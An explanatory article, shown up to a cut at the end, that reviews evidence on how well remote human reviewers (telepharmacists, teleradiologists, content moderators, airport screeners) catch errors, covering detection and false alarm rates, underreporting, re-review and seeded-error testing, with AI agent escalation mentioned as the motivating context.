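# Does remote, high-throughput human verification catch errors?

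## What does a remote reviewer do, and how can anyone tell what was missed?

In remote human verification, a reviewer checks someone else's work from another location and can pass, stop or correct it. For example, a pharmacist approves over video the tablets that a technician has counted out in another town, a radiologist reads a scan from a hospital they may never have visited, and a content moderator decides whether a post should stay online. Reviewers work through long streams of items, most of them sound, and their employers care about throughput, the number of items one reviewer handles per hour or shift.

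Companies that deploy AI agents (software that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages) often let some of an agent's actions go ahead automatically and send others to a person for approval, a step known as escalation. Older jobs with the same arrangement provide a long record of how well reviewers catch errors. That record needs careful reading because nobody could count the faults a reviewer missed at the time, and that is the most useful number.

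### Three jobs

*Telepharmacy Services* (Baldoni, Amenta and Ricci, 2019) traces the modern form of remote pharmacy work to North Dakota in the early 2000s, after many rural pharmacies had closed. A technician at the rural site takes in the prescription, then picks, counts and labels the medicine. Before the patient gets it, the technician shows the prescription and the filled container to a camera, and a pharmacist elsewhere compares the two and releases the medicine or sends it back. The pharmacist can see only what is on camera, and at two French hospitals where pharmacists supervised the mixing of cancer drugs this way, the cameras had to sit outside the working area to avoid contaminating the preparation.

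Pharmacists can review hospital orders remotely without a camera. A project that began in 2010 set up a central office in Fargo where pharmacists reviewed prescriptions for 17 small rural hospitals in North Dakota and Minnesota. The doctor's order appears on a screen, and the pharmacist checks the drug and dose against the patient's record, then approves the order or contacts the ward. In three small Californian hospitals, this review took place before an automated cabinet dispensed the drug, so a pharmacist could stop a bad order before a nurse received the drug.

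When a pharmacist misses an error, the patient is often the person best placed to notice it. In *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*, Mäkinen, Holmström and colleagues (2024) analysed 19,550 errors that were not caught before the medicine left the pharmacy. All were from ordinary pharmacies, not remote ones. Patients found half of the errors, their relatives another 7%, and pharmacy staff 30%.

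A radiologist who reads for another site receives the images over a network, with a short note on why the doctor wanted them and, if available, the patient's earlier scans. The radiologist searches the images, interprets any findings, writes a report and telephones if a finding is urgent, but cannot examine the patient. In *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) distinguish perceptual errors, in which the radiologist overlooks something visible, from cognitive errors, in which the radiologist sees it but misinterprets it.

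The treating doctor, a surgeon, a pathologist, or whoever reads the next scan might discover the mistake, but the person who made it may never hear about it. Burti and colleagues, writing about animal patients, point out that image readers are involved at one stage of a case and often have no access to the outcome. A radiologist who reads human scans for a distant hospital can easily end up in the same position, not knowing which of their reports were wrong.

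A content moderator works through a queue of posts that users reported or software flagged, according to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the field's professional association, TSPA. The moderator opens each post, sometimes along with the user's history, and compares it with the platform's policy. Guidelines may specify how much of a long video to watch and whether to follow links. The moderator then leaves the post up, removes it, or restricts it, for example with a warning label, and the system logs how long the decision took.

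Some moderation mistakes are much more likely to be noticed than others. A user whose post is wrongly removed knows at once and can appeal. When a moderator wrongly leaves a post up, the person who reported it may notice, and some platforms let that person appeal too. If software flagged the post, there may be no reporter to notice the mistake or appeal.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 items, of which 1% are faulty (the prevalence). The reviewer catches 80% of the faulty items (the detection rate) and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones (the false alarm rate). The detection rate is called sensitivity in medical papers and the hit rate in airport papers.

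| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

So the reviewer catches 80 faults and misses 20. About 0.2% of the items that reach the customer are faulty, down from 1%. The reviewer also flags 198 sound items by mistake. About seven in ten flags are false, even with a false alarm rate of 2%, because sound items outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1.

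The decision threshold is how much evidence a reviewer needs before flagging an item. A reviewer can lower it without getting any better at the job. Suppose the same person becomes more cautious and now catches 90 of the 100 faults but flags 5% of the sound items. That catches ten more faults but raises the number of false alarms from 198 to 495. A reviewer who flagged everything would catch every fault and be useless, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss does. According to TSPA's guide, when posts signal an imminent risk of serious physical harm, it may be worth accepting several wrongful removals for every post that is missed. Thresholds also drift when faults are rare, a problem with its own research literature.

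Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. The reviewer in the table makes 218 wrong decisions out of 10,000 and so gets 97.8% right, but someone who passed every item without opening it would get 99% right. Moderation teams commonly track the percentage of all decisions that were incorrect, though TSPA advises breaking it down by type of error. Some employers also turn such scores into targets, which affects reviewers' decisions.

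### Six errors in half a million prescriptions

Organisations rarely know their reviewers' detection rate. What they usually have is a recorded error rate: the errors that someone later found and logged, divided by the items handled. For missed faults the two are connected like this:

recorded error rate = prevalence × (1 − detection rate) × share of misses that someone later finds and logs

The recorded rate of missed faults depends on three unknowns, which are the prevalence of faults, the share the reviewer catches, and the share of misses that come to light. If prevalence is 1%, the log would show the same 5 per 10,000 for a reviewer who catches 95% of faults when every miss comes to light, one who catches 80% when a quarter of the misses do, and one who catches half when a tenth do.

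*Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services* (Gao, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes the online pharmacy of West China Hospital in Chengdu, where patients with chronic diseases consulted a doctor through an app and could have their medicines sent home. Software screened each prescription, a pharmacist reviewed and signed it, and pharmacists checked again when they dispensed the medicine. In three years the reviewers checked 552,121 prescriptions and turned back 81,152 (14.7%). The hospital logged six review errors, a rate of 0.0011%, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the service is safe.

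The hospital's own pharmacists found those errors at the dispensing bench, during a check that also had to confirm that the right medicine was going to the right person. Gao and colleagues' methods include no independent re-review of approved prescriptions. Most of the errors the pharmacists found were conspicuous. One prescription was for 0.01 tablets of a diuretic, another was for 0.5 mg of tenofovir, an antiviral whose normal dose is 300 mg, and a third had "brain obstruction" where the doctor meant a chronic lung disease. Only one of the misses, a pair of diabetes drugs that work in the same way, took much pharmacology to spot. The sixth error was a false alarm, in which a pharmacist had wrongly queried a drug for Parkinson's disease.

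The six errors in the log are the ones that colleagues happened to notice and write down. The bench could not have checked every prescription, since the hospital delivered only 373,936 of them. If the bench had found every miss and every rejection was justified, the reviewers would have caught 81,152 faulty prescriptions and missed five. That is a detection rate of 99.99%, which is very hard to believe, even with software helping. The true number of misses could be many times larger without changing anything in the paper.

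Incident reports can miss nearly all the errors that an audit finds. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two large Sydney hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors. Staff had filed incident reports for about 1 in every 1,000 of them. Of the 539 errors that could plausibly have harmed someone, staff had failed to detect 421, or 78%. These were ordinary ward and pharmacy staff, so the figure doesn't estimate how many errors a dedicated reviewer would miss. The audit does show that the number of incident reports is not a reliable guide to the number of errors. One hospital filed more reports than the other but had fewer errors at audit, so a regulator relying on the reports would have ranked the two the wrong way round.

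A volume from the National Academies Press lists time pressure, fear of punishment and the sense that reporting does no good as reasons that errors go unreported. Bruce Gordon, a consultant on medical error, told Drug Topics, in *Despite all the talk, new study finds Rx error rate still high*, that a hospital where errors go unreported ought to admit, "I am not seeing it because I'm not looking for it."

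### Ways of looking

The cheapest way to find missed errors is to wait for patients, users or treating doctors to report them. They find real errors that bother them, but they can report only what they recognise. A patient may notice that the tablets are a different strength from last month's, but is much less likely to notice that two drugs interact. Reporting is also patchy. In any given year, only 59% to 68% of eligible Finnish pharmacies reported anything to the register that Mäkinen and colleagues used. In content moderation, users' complaints are heavily skewed towards wrongful removals. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* recommends appeals as an inexpensive source of evidence on these mistakes, but warns that appealed decisions differ from decisions in general.

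Researchers who instead watch the work or recheck it themselves find many more errors. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues, 2025) collected 73 studies from around the world. Four of those on dispensing errors show how widely the results vary.

| How the errors came to light | Setting | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions or items |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reported their own | 40 Danish pharmacies | 1.4 |
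| Staff reported their own | 35 British pharmacies | 4 |
| Researchers observed | 50 American pharmacies | 157 |
| Researchers checked medicines against prescriptions | 11 British pharmacies | 332 |

Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the researchers' counts include faults that the pharmacy might still have corrected before the patient left. Adding the near misses that the 35 British pharmacies reported raises their figure from 4 to 26, but the two groups of pharmacies, both in the same country, still differ by a factor of about twelve. Denominators also differ. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* cites a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled 62 studies, with results from 0 to 33%, into a worldwide rate of 1.6%, and attributes much of that range to the choice of denominator. All of these figures count what was wrong at the end of the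 process and leave out faults caught earlier, so none of them is a detection rate.

*Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients*, a 2025 review, notes that staff may work differently under direct observation and so make fewer errors than usual. Even so, when Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 180 nurses through 7,451 drug administrations, 27% of the administrations contained at least one error, and none of those errors had an incident report. Direct observation works best for physical tasks, where an observer can see errors such as a nurse picking up the wrong vial. Someone watching a radiologist read a scan can't tell that a tumour was missed without already knowing it is there.

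The usual tool for judgments of that kind is re-review, in which someone decides a sample of finished items again, ideally without knowing the original decision. Moderation teams do this routinely. Re-review takes a lot of work when faults are rare. In the 10,000-item example, a 5% random sample of the passed items means 486 fresh reviews, which will contain one missed fault on average. Teams can find more faults per hour by weighting the sample towards risky material, but they then have to correct for the weighting to get an overall rate.

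Re-review also produces a count of discrepancies, which people easily mistake for a count of errors. A discrepancy is a disagreement between a first reading and a later one. To call it an error by the first reader, one needs a reference standard that shows who was right, which in medicine means something like a tissue sample, the findings at surgery or the later course of the illness. Burti and colleagues stress this distinction, and also that two readers who agree may both be wrong.

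If a second, equally accurate reviewer independently checked all 10,000 items in the running example, the two reviewers would disagree on about 420 of them. The second reviewer would be wrong in half of those cases. Only 32 of the disagreements would involve a faulty item, and in 16 of those the second reviewer would catch a fault the first had missed. The first reviewer's other 4 misses would stay hidden because both reviewers passed them, and that number would grow if the two shared training or habits that made them overlook the same things. The discrepancy rate of 4.2% would therefore be a bad estimate of both the share of faults the first reviewer missed (20%) and the share of decisions the first reviewer got wrong (2.2%). Much of the evidence on remote radiology is reported as discrepancy rates.

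In moderation, even the reference standard is uncertain. If a policy is vague, two careful moderators can disagree without either being clearly wrong, which is roughly why TSPA treats consistency between reviewers as a separate measure from error.

### Planting the faults

The remaining approach is to plant known faults, called seeded errors, in the normal stream of work and see whether the reviewer catches them. This gets around the lack of a reference standard, because whoever planted the faults knows the right answers and can record each one as caught or missed. Moderation teams do a version of this, which TSPA calls reverse quality sampling, by putting already-decided posts back into the queue. The posts have to look exactly like live ones, which is difficult when the moderator would normally check the user's history, or when an old post concerns an emergency that has long since passed.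 Old posts may also not represent what reviewers now see.

Airports have done this on the largest scale. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* quotes a 1964 discussion of it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that American checkpoints would soon get Threat Image Projection, which would show security staff fictitious guns and other weapons at random and record their responses. The system is still in everyday use. govdiff's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025), a copy of a British government page, lists the approved sets of fictitious threats, and officials updated the list as recently as July 2026.

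*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection works. The X-ray machine holds a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other banned items. It adds one of them to the image of a real passenger's bag, which happened for about 2.9% of bags at the airport studied. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the projection; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The screeners at this airport sat beside the X-ray machine, but the same method can be applied to remote reviewers.

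Buser and colleagues analysed four years of data covering 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 screeners. They compared screeners' scores on the projected threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is decent evidence that seeded errors can be used to tell stronger reviewers from weaker ones, provided each reviewer sees enough of them.

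The scores overestimate the actual detection rate. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items and a higher share of the projected ones. To find out why, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 professional screeners 600 images from a large European airport (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). In about one image in six, the projected item lay at an angle that did not fit its surroundings, which made it easier to spot. This accounted for only about one percentage point of the airport's recorded detection rate of 88%. Easy bags had a much larger effect, as detection fell by about ten points when the least cluttered images were left out. A real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Familiarity may inflate the scores further, since screeners see the same library of images for years. Buser and colleagues found that scores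 rose over the four years, but could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had only come to recognize the pictures.

Seeding also changes how reviewers work. Real bombs are so rare that an airport screener may never see one, so airports show screeners fake ones, partly to keep them expecting to find something. A detection rate measured with seeds may therefore not hold without them.

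The system Buser and colleagues studied also did not measure the false alarm rate. It recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were correct, for a bottle of liquid over the limit or a laptop left inside. A screener's score would have risen whether the screener had improved or had only become more suspicious.

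## Does checking from a distance catch fewer errors?

Remote checkers might miss more errors than colleagues on the spot, because a pharmacist on a video link cannot pick up the bottle and a radiologist in another city cannot ask the patient where it hurts. Few researchers have tested this, although remote pharmacies have been open for more than twenty years. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* notes that only one of the 62 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis of dispensing errors looked at a remote service. The results of that study, which comes from North Dakota, look bad for remote checking by one measure and fine by another.

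### Fourteen shops without a pharmacist

*Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates* (Friesner, Scott and colleagues, 2011) compared 14 remote sites with eight ordinary pharmacies from January 2005 to September 2008. Each remote site had one or two technicians, usually in a town of fewer than 1,500 people, and a pharmacist on a video link from a larger town. The ordinary pharmacies had a pharmacist in the building and did not use the link. State rules kept the rest of the process at the remote sites the same as in any other pharmacy.

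Staff in both groups logged their own mistakes in a web-based system, which took about 30 seconds per entry. They noted where each mistake arose and at what point someone caught it. Mistakes caught before the patient received the medicine counted as near misses, and those found afterwards counted as errors.

| | Remote sites | Ordinary pharmacies |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 47,078 | 123,346 |
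| Recorded mistakes | 631 (1.34%) | 1,002 (0.81%) |
| Stopped before the patient | 553 | 877 |
| Reached the patient | 78 (0.17%) | 125 (0.10%) |
| Share of recorded mistakes stopped | 87.6% | 87.5% |

The fourth row shows that a prescription from a remote site was about 60% more likely to reach the patient with a recorded error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the last row, which Friesner and colleagues did not calculate, suggests that remote sites made more mistakes, or at least recorded more, and stopped about the same share of them as other sites did. In the terms of the previous section, prevalence was higher at remote sites, and the detection rate of the whole chain of checks was about equal.

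The match is less exact than it looks. With this many mistakes, chance could easily hide a true difference of three percentage points in either direction. The shares also varied a lot from year to year.

| | Remote sites: mistakes stopped | Ordinary pharmacies: mistakes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2005 | 208 of 221 (94%) | 189 of 215 (88%) |
| Year to September 2006 | 93 of 110 (85%) | 242 of 268 (90%) |
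| Year to September 2007 | 116 of 136 (85%) | 353 of 391 (90%) |
| Year to September 2008 | 136 of 164 (83%) | 93 of 128 (73%) |

In the middle two years, the remote sites let through about 15% of their recorded mistakes and the ordinary pharmacies about 10%. In the last year, the ordinary pharmacies did much worse. These differences happen to almost cancel out over the whole period. The study is therefore decent evidence that remote sites don't let through a much larger share of mistakes, such as twice the share, but it can't rule out an increase of a few percentage points.

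### Where the extra mistakes came from

Most of the additional mistakes at the remote sites happened while a technician was filling the prescription, before the pharmacist's final check. Filling accounted for 37.7% of recorded mistakes there, compared with 15.6% at the ordinary pharmacies. The pattern is clearer in the number of mistakes per prescription.

| Where the mistake arose | Remote sites, per 10,000 prescriptions | Ordinary pharmacies, per 10,000 prescriptions |
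|---|---|---|
| Entering the prescription in the computer | 75 | 64 |
| Filling it | 51 | 13 |
| Elsewhere | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 134 | 81 |

Filling errors accounted for 38 of the 53 extra mistakes per 10,000 prescriptions. The largest increase was in picking the wrong strength of the right drug, which happened about 20 times per 10,000 prescriptions at remote sites and 2 times per 10,000 at ordinary ones. A technician working alone, with no colleague nearby to notice, might well make that mistake more often. Remote sites may also just have recorded it more often, because an on-site pharmacist can quickly swap the bottle without recording the error, whereas a remote pharmacist has to explain the problem to someone else. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

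In the log, the final pharmacist check caught 58.2% of all recorded mistakes at remote sites and 69.0% at ordinary pharmacies. Other people caught a larger share at remote sites. A "partner check" caught 10.1% at remote sites against 3.5% at ordinary pharmacies, staff noticed 6.2% against 3.9% during filling, and 3.5% against 0.5% were caught at delivery.

The pharmacist may catch a smaller share of mistakes because colleagues have already removed some, so a fairer measure counts only mistakes that reached the final check. At the remote sites, the pharmacist caught 367 of these, and another 117 were found later, when staff audited waiting orders, advised the patient or handed over the medicine, or when the patient noticed. The detection rate was therefore 76%. At ordinary pharmacies, the pharmacist caught 691 and another 167 were found later, a rate of 81%. Friesner and colleagues do not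 say whether partner checks came before or after the pharmacist's. If they came after, the rates fall to 67% at the remote sites and 77% at ordinary pharmacies.

Either way, the check over video looks somewhat weaker than the check in person, and staff at the remote site seem to have compensated. This is a rough estimate from small numbers, and both rates leave out mistakes that nobody discovered. The 87.6% rate comes from a pharmacy with a technician at the counter as well as a pharmacist on video, so an employer who kept only the pharmacist on video should expect a lower rate.

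### How far to trust the log

All the results above rely on mistakes that staff chose to report. Friesner and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes were likely underreported, but argue that underreporting was probably similar in both groups and so doesn't affect the comparison. That assumption could plausibly fail at the remote sites, where a patient who brings back the wrong tablets meets the technician who filled the bottle. Each pharmacy chose whether technicians or pharmacists logged mistakes, so that technician may have been responsible for reporting their own error.

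Friesner and colleagues also take comfort from a national study in which observers found errors in 1.7% of prescriptions at 50 pharmacies, since both North Dakota rates are lower. The comparison doesn't work. The observers counted faults in filled prescriptions, while most of the North Dakota mistakes are near misses that staff had already put right. The comparable North Dakota figures are 0.17% and 0.10%, and a large part of the gap is probably errors that nobody logged. If remote sites had really let out faulty prescriptions at the observers' rate, about 800 would have reached patients instead of 78. With 553 caught, the share stopped would be 41%. (Staff probably left some near misses out of the log too, which would push the figure back up.)

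The trend over time raises a similar doubt. Recorded mistakes at remote sites fell from 1.86% of prescriptions in 2005 to 0.98% in the final year, but only near misses declined. Errors that reached patients rose from 0.11% to 0.17%. Friesner and colleagues suggest that staff were getting used to the new system, but in that case errors that reached patients should have fallen too. Staff who had grown tired of logging near misses would have produced much the same pattern.

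The prescription counts are much lower than the pharmacies' stated volumes. Friesner and colleagues say a remote site handled 40 to 100 prescriptions a day and most other pharmacies in the study handled 75 to 400. But in the last year the 14 remote sites together recorded 16,672 prescriptions, or about five per site per working day. The eight ordinary pharmacies recorded 17,472, or about nine each per day, down from 43,611 in total the year before. The paper does not explain the gap. Perhaps the pharmacies used the system only some of the time. If so, every rate per prescription depends on which days they used it, and the 0.17% and 0.10% rates are less reliable than they look. The share of mistakes stopped is more reliable because it isn't calculated from the number of prescriptions.

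The disagreements within the paper are trivial by comparison. The abstract gives 887 near misses for the ordinary pharmacies, while the main table gives 877. A breakdown of where staff caught mistakes puts patient discoveries at 76 and 129 instead of 78 and 125. Using 76 and 129 changes the shares of mistakes stopped to 88.0% and 87.1%.

The pharmacies were not a random sample either. The ordinary ones had volunteered in response to a letter from the state pharmacy board, and their owners were considered progressive by their peers. These pharmacies may have been better than average, which would make the remote sites look worse than they would in a comparison with typical pharmacies.

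The pace was also slow compared with a moderation queue. Each remote site handled 40 to 100 prescriptions a day, so it sent its supervising pharmacist about 5 to 12 an hour. The pharmacist had other work as well, but still had time to look at each prescription. The study therefore doesn't show how distance affects a reviewer who clears hundreds of items an hour.

### The same pharmacists in their own shops

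A pharmacist who supervises a remote site also has a pharmacy to run, and Friesner and colleagues wondered whether the extra duty would affect errors there. A follow-up, *Differences in medication errors between central and remote site telepharmacies*, compared the same 14 remote sites with ten pharmacies that supervised such sites. According to Pharmacy Times' *Rural Telepharmacies Do Not Have Higher Error Rates* (2012), the supervising pharmacies recorded 895 errors in 62,480 prescriptions, stopped 723 of them and let 172 through.

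| | Mistakes per 10,000 prescriptions | Errors reaching patients per 10,000 | Share of mistakes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sites | 134 | 17 | 87.6% |
| Supervising pharmacies | 143 | 28 | 80.8% |
| Ordinary pharmacies with no remote site | 81 | 10 | 87.5% |

In this comparison, the remote sites did better than the supervising pharmacies. The comparison is better in one respect, because pharmacists at the supervising pharmacies also checked the remote prescriptions, so differences in skill should matter less. According to Pharmacy Times, pharmacists were also more likely to find a mistake at the final check when they were supervising a remote site than at the supervising pharmacies.

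The camera may help pharmacists catch errors. A remote check is a separate task, in which the technician holds up the bottle and waits for approval, while a pharmacist in a busy shop may check a prescription with a customer talking at the counter. But the supervising pharmacies let errors through at nearly three times the rate of the ordinary ones, possibly because supervising remote sites took attention away from their own customers. They may also just have logged errors more honestly. Without figures from before they took on remote sites, there is no way to tell.

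It seems clear that the two groups of pharmacies with a pharmacist on the premises, ordinary and supervising, differed by about seven percentage points in the share of mistakes they stopped. The difference between remote checking and the ordinary pharmacies was smaller than that, and remote checking stopped a larger share than the supervising pharmacies did. The choice of comparison pharmacies matters at least as much as whether the pharmacist is in the room.

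A later study, *Telepharmacy and Quality of Medication Use in Rural Areas, 2013–2019* (Pathak, Haynes and colleagues, 2020), followed 2,832 patients at three telepharmacies and the three pharmacies that supported them. Patients at both kinds of pharmacy refilled their diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol medicines about equally regularly, and older patients were about equally likely to receive drugs considered risky for them. These results don't show whether the pharmacies caught errors, because patients can refill regularly even if they are given the wrong tablets. Three of the four authors had funding from Cardinal Health, which owns the telepharmacy software.

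### When the alternative is nobody

Small hospitals often use remote pharmacists because they have no on-site pharmacist at night, or none at all. Studies of these services compare remote review with little or no review. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to use the service, but it can't show whether a remote pharmacist catches as many errors as one on site.

Schneider (2013), in *Evaluating the impact of telepharmacy*, studied the three Californian hospitals where a remote pharmacist began to review orders before the drug cabinet released a dose. Before that, when the pharmacy was closed, nurses took drugs from the cabinet or a night supervisor fetched them, and a pharmacist looked at the orders the next morning. Nurses could override the system in both periods. The number of times they took a drug without review fell by 35%, from 2,361 in two weeks before the change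 to 1,527 in two weeks after it. Schneider examined patient records for the high-risk drugs among these overrides and found 37 errors in 227 records before the change and 5 in 123 after it.

The fall from 37 errors to 5 doesn't show that the remote pharmacists caught more errors, because all the errors in both counts involved drugs that a nurse had taken without waiting for a pharmacist. Fewer of these overrides meant fewer chances for such errors, which is a real benefit. The error rate among the remaining overrides also dropped, from 16% to 4%, but pharmacist review can't be the direct cause because nurses took those drugs without it. Schneider did not audit the orders that the remote pharmacists approved, so the study contains no information about what they missed.

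Pharmacists also intervened more often, with interventions rising from 15 a week to about 98. The earlier figure comes from the hospitals' pharmacists, who reported their own interventions, including phone calls at home, while the later one comes from the records of the company that sold the service. About 40% of the later interventions were consultations, questions about which drugs the hospital stocks, or changes to a preferred drug. The kinds of intervention that appear in both periods rose from 15 to about 48 a week, which is still good evidence that some problems go uncorrected when no pharmacist is available.

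The Australian evidence has a stronger design. Nott, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A stepped wedge randomised controlled trial assessing the efficacy and patient acceptability*, introduced remote pharmacists at eight rural hospitals that had no pharmacist on site. Two experienced pharmacists covered four hospitals each by video and through the electronic patient record. In this stepped-wedge trial, all eight hospitals eventually got the service, but they started in random order at one-month intervals. Researchers could therefore compare hospitals that had switched with those still waiting, and allow for changes that affected all of them over time.

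The main outcome was medication reconciliation, in which someone compares what a patient was taking at home with what the hospital has prescribed and resolves the differences. Staff completed this on admission for 44% of patients before the service and 85% with it. The share of patients with a full medication history rose from 19% to 82%. Doctors reconciled medicines on admission at nearly the same rate as before, once Nott and colleagues allowed for time trends, so the pharmacists account for most of the gain. The pharmacists documented 879 problems with patients' medicines, and 61% of patients had at least one.

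People can therefore do this work remotely and find errors, but the results on speed were weaker. The rate of reconciliation within the target time, by midnight the following day, rose from 40% to 55% in the raw figures, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment. The pharmacists worked office hours on weekdays, so a patient admitted on Friday evening would have waited until Monday.

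Reported medication errors did not change, but Nott and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to detect a change. A change would also have been hard to interpret, because staff report so few errors and might report more when a pharmacist draws attention to them.

### Looking at a picture of the medicine

In these studies, remote checking differs from on-site checking in more than distance, chiefly in the use of a screen. A pharmacist who checks a photograph cannot handle the bottle, whether they are in the next room or another state. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, write that most pharmacists still check a physical bottle but that the industry is moving towards images. Researchers could isolate the effect of the screen by filling a few hundred bottles, some of them wrongly,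 and having pharmacists check each one once by hand and once from a photograph.

Tsai and colleagues had 30 pharmacists each compare 200 photographs of filled bottles with reference images on a screen. Of every 100 fills, 24 were wrong. They were studying where pharmacists looked when software offered advice, so they had no group checking the actual bottles for comparison.

*Scaling Up Telepharmacy for the Future* (Drug Topics, 2021) describes a trial at four University of North Carolina pharmacies that compared on-site and remote pharmacists when both checked on a screen. Technicians mixed intravenous drugs using a system that weighs the ingredients and photographs the steps. For 90 days, an on-site pharmacist and a remote pharmacist both checked each product in the trial. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of errors they found, though the remote pharmacists took longer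 over each check.

The pharmacist on site was looking at the same photographs as the remote one. Lindsey Amerine, who proposed the trial, told Drug Topics that there was no obvious difference between reviewing the images in the next room and reviewing them 25 miles away. That seems right, because distance alone probably doesn't affect what two reviewers notice if they see the same screen and have the same records. A lack of significant difference is weak evidence that they perform equally well, particularly when the scale does part of the checking. The more serious worry about remote review is what the screen doesn't show either pharmacist.

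*Asynchronous Validation and Documentation of Sterile Compounding in a Hospital Pharmacy* (Lebel, Thibault and Bussières, 2010) describes remote checking at a hospital in Montreal. Technicians who mixed cancer drugs in a clean room pressed a foot pedal to photograph each preparation, and a pharmacist outside checked the picture later. Each photograph had to show everything the pharmacist needed to verify the ingredients, amounts and labels, including the patient's label, the source vials with their batch numbers and expiry dates, and the volume of liquid in the syringe. A pharmacist would normally also consider the technician's technique, but the photographs did not show it, and the hospital covered it through separate training.

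Two other hospitals in Quebec had used live video instead, which let the pharmacist watch the technique. At one of them, the picture was not sharp enough to read batch numbers and expiry dates, so staff checked those after the product had left the clean room. Equipment also failed in Montreal, where particles settled on the camera sensors and distorted the pictures, and one sensor cracked within weeks.

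The Montreal pharmacists took 51,278 photographs over 467 working days. If each photograph replaced a visit to the clean room, staff avoided nearly 14 interruptions an hour. The pharmacist could finish one task before starting the next, and the technician didn't have to wait. Lebel and colleagues argue that fewer interruptions should mean fewer errors, which is plausible, but they did not measure how many errors the pharmacists caught. The photographs also served as a record. When three patients had seizures after the same treatment, the hospital could establish from the photographs that all three doses came from a single manufacturer's batch.

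A subtler risk arises when the person whose work is under review also presents the evidence, because the reviewer may partly be checking that person's description. A technician who says "five millilitres of this" while holding up a syringe has told the pharmacist what to expect. *Impact of technology-assisted versus manual sterile compounding on safety and efficiency* describes how a Canadian community hospital dealt with this during live video checks. The technician called out, gave the patient's name and showed the label to the camera. The pharmacist then found the order independently and compared the drug, dose and quantities with what was on screen. This takes longer than relying on the technician's description.

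*Obtaining medication histories via telepharmacy* compared the medication histories that one pharmacist took from patients by telephone and again in person. Most histories matched completely, and three-quarters of the discrepancies were low-risk. Discrepancies were more likely to involve non-prescription medicines or skin products such as creams. People tend not to think of a cream as medication, and a pharmacist who can't see it has to remember to ask. The pharmacist may have remembered answers from the earlier interview, so the true differences could be larger. A list of extra questions would probably recover much of the missing information.

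### What a radiologist loses

A scan is already a picture, so a remote radiologist loses less than a remote pharmacist does. On a suitable monitor, a chest image is the same at home as in the hospital, but the radiologist can lose the context around it.

Earlier scans are probably the most valuable information a remote radiologist may lack. A small spot in the lung that looked the same three years ago is usually harmless, while a new one needs attention, and a radiologist can't tell which it is from a single scan. If the earlier scan is in another hospital's archive, the remote radiologist may have to describe the spot as uncertain and recommend a follow-up. If an on-site radiologist later pulls up the old scan and reports no change, the log will show a discrepancy, even though both radiologists read the new scan correctly and only the second had the old one for comparison.

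The clinical history also guides the search. A radiologist who reads "pain after fall" looks for a fracture, and one who reads "pain at the base of the thumb after fall" knows where to look. History matters even more for interpretation, since the same cloudy patch on a lung can be infection, bleeding or fluid depending on what has happened to the patient. A missing history should therefore cause more cognitive errors than perceptual ones, in Burti and colleagues' terms.

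Working remotely can also make it harder for radiologists to talk with other doctors. A surgeon who stops by the reading room may mention something the request left out, or ask a question that prompts the radiologist to look at the images again. A remote radiologist can phone, but someone has to find the number and the doctor has to be free to answer.

Technology can restore most of what remote readers lose. They can get earlier scans from a shared image archive and laboratory results and notes from the electronic record, and a messaging system makes it easier to reach the treating doctor. But using these systems takes time. A radiologist who covers one hospital learns one system, while someone who reads for twenty may need to log in to several and may skip the old records when the queue is long. All of these losses also occur inside hospitals, where radiologists may receive a three-word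 history or fail to reach the surgeon. A remote reader with full access to the record may well be better informed than an on-site reader without it.

### The morning re-read

Many radiology departments can compare remote and on-site reading with little extra work because of how they cover the night. When a patient has a scan overnight, a radiologist elsewhere sends a preliminary report, and the doctors act on it. The next day, a radiologist at the hospital reads the same scan and issues the final report. If the two radiologists disagree in a way that matters, the department logs a discrepancy.

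The resulting percentage does not measure the effect of distance alone, because many other things change between the two readings. The remote radiologist was working at night and may have been tired. The hospital may send brain scans to a specialist in brain imaging in the morning, whereas the night reader took every kind of scan. By morning there may also be blood results, a second scan or the findings of an operation, which make the final reader's task easier.

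Some features of the arrangement push the discrepancy rate the other way. The final reader usually has the preliminary report, and it is easier to agree with a colleague's finding than to start from scratch. The final reader also often decides who was right and how much the disagreement mattered, despite being a party to it. The remote company would have a conflict of interest too if it did the judging. A panel that doesn't know where each report came from would be better.

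Suppose a hospital had the following discrepancy rates, all judged by the same blinded panel. The numbers are invented.

| Who read the scan first | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|
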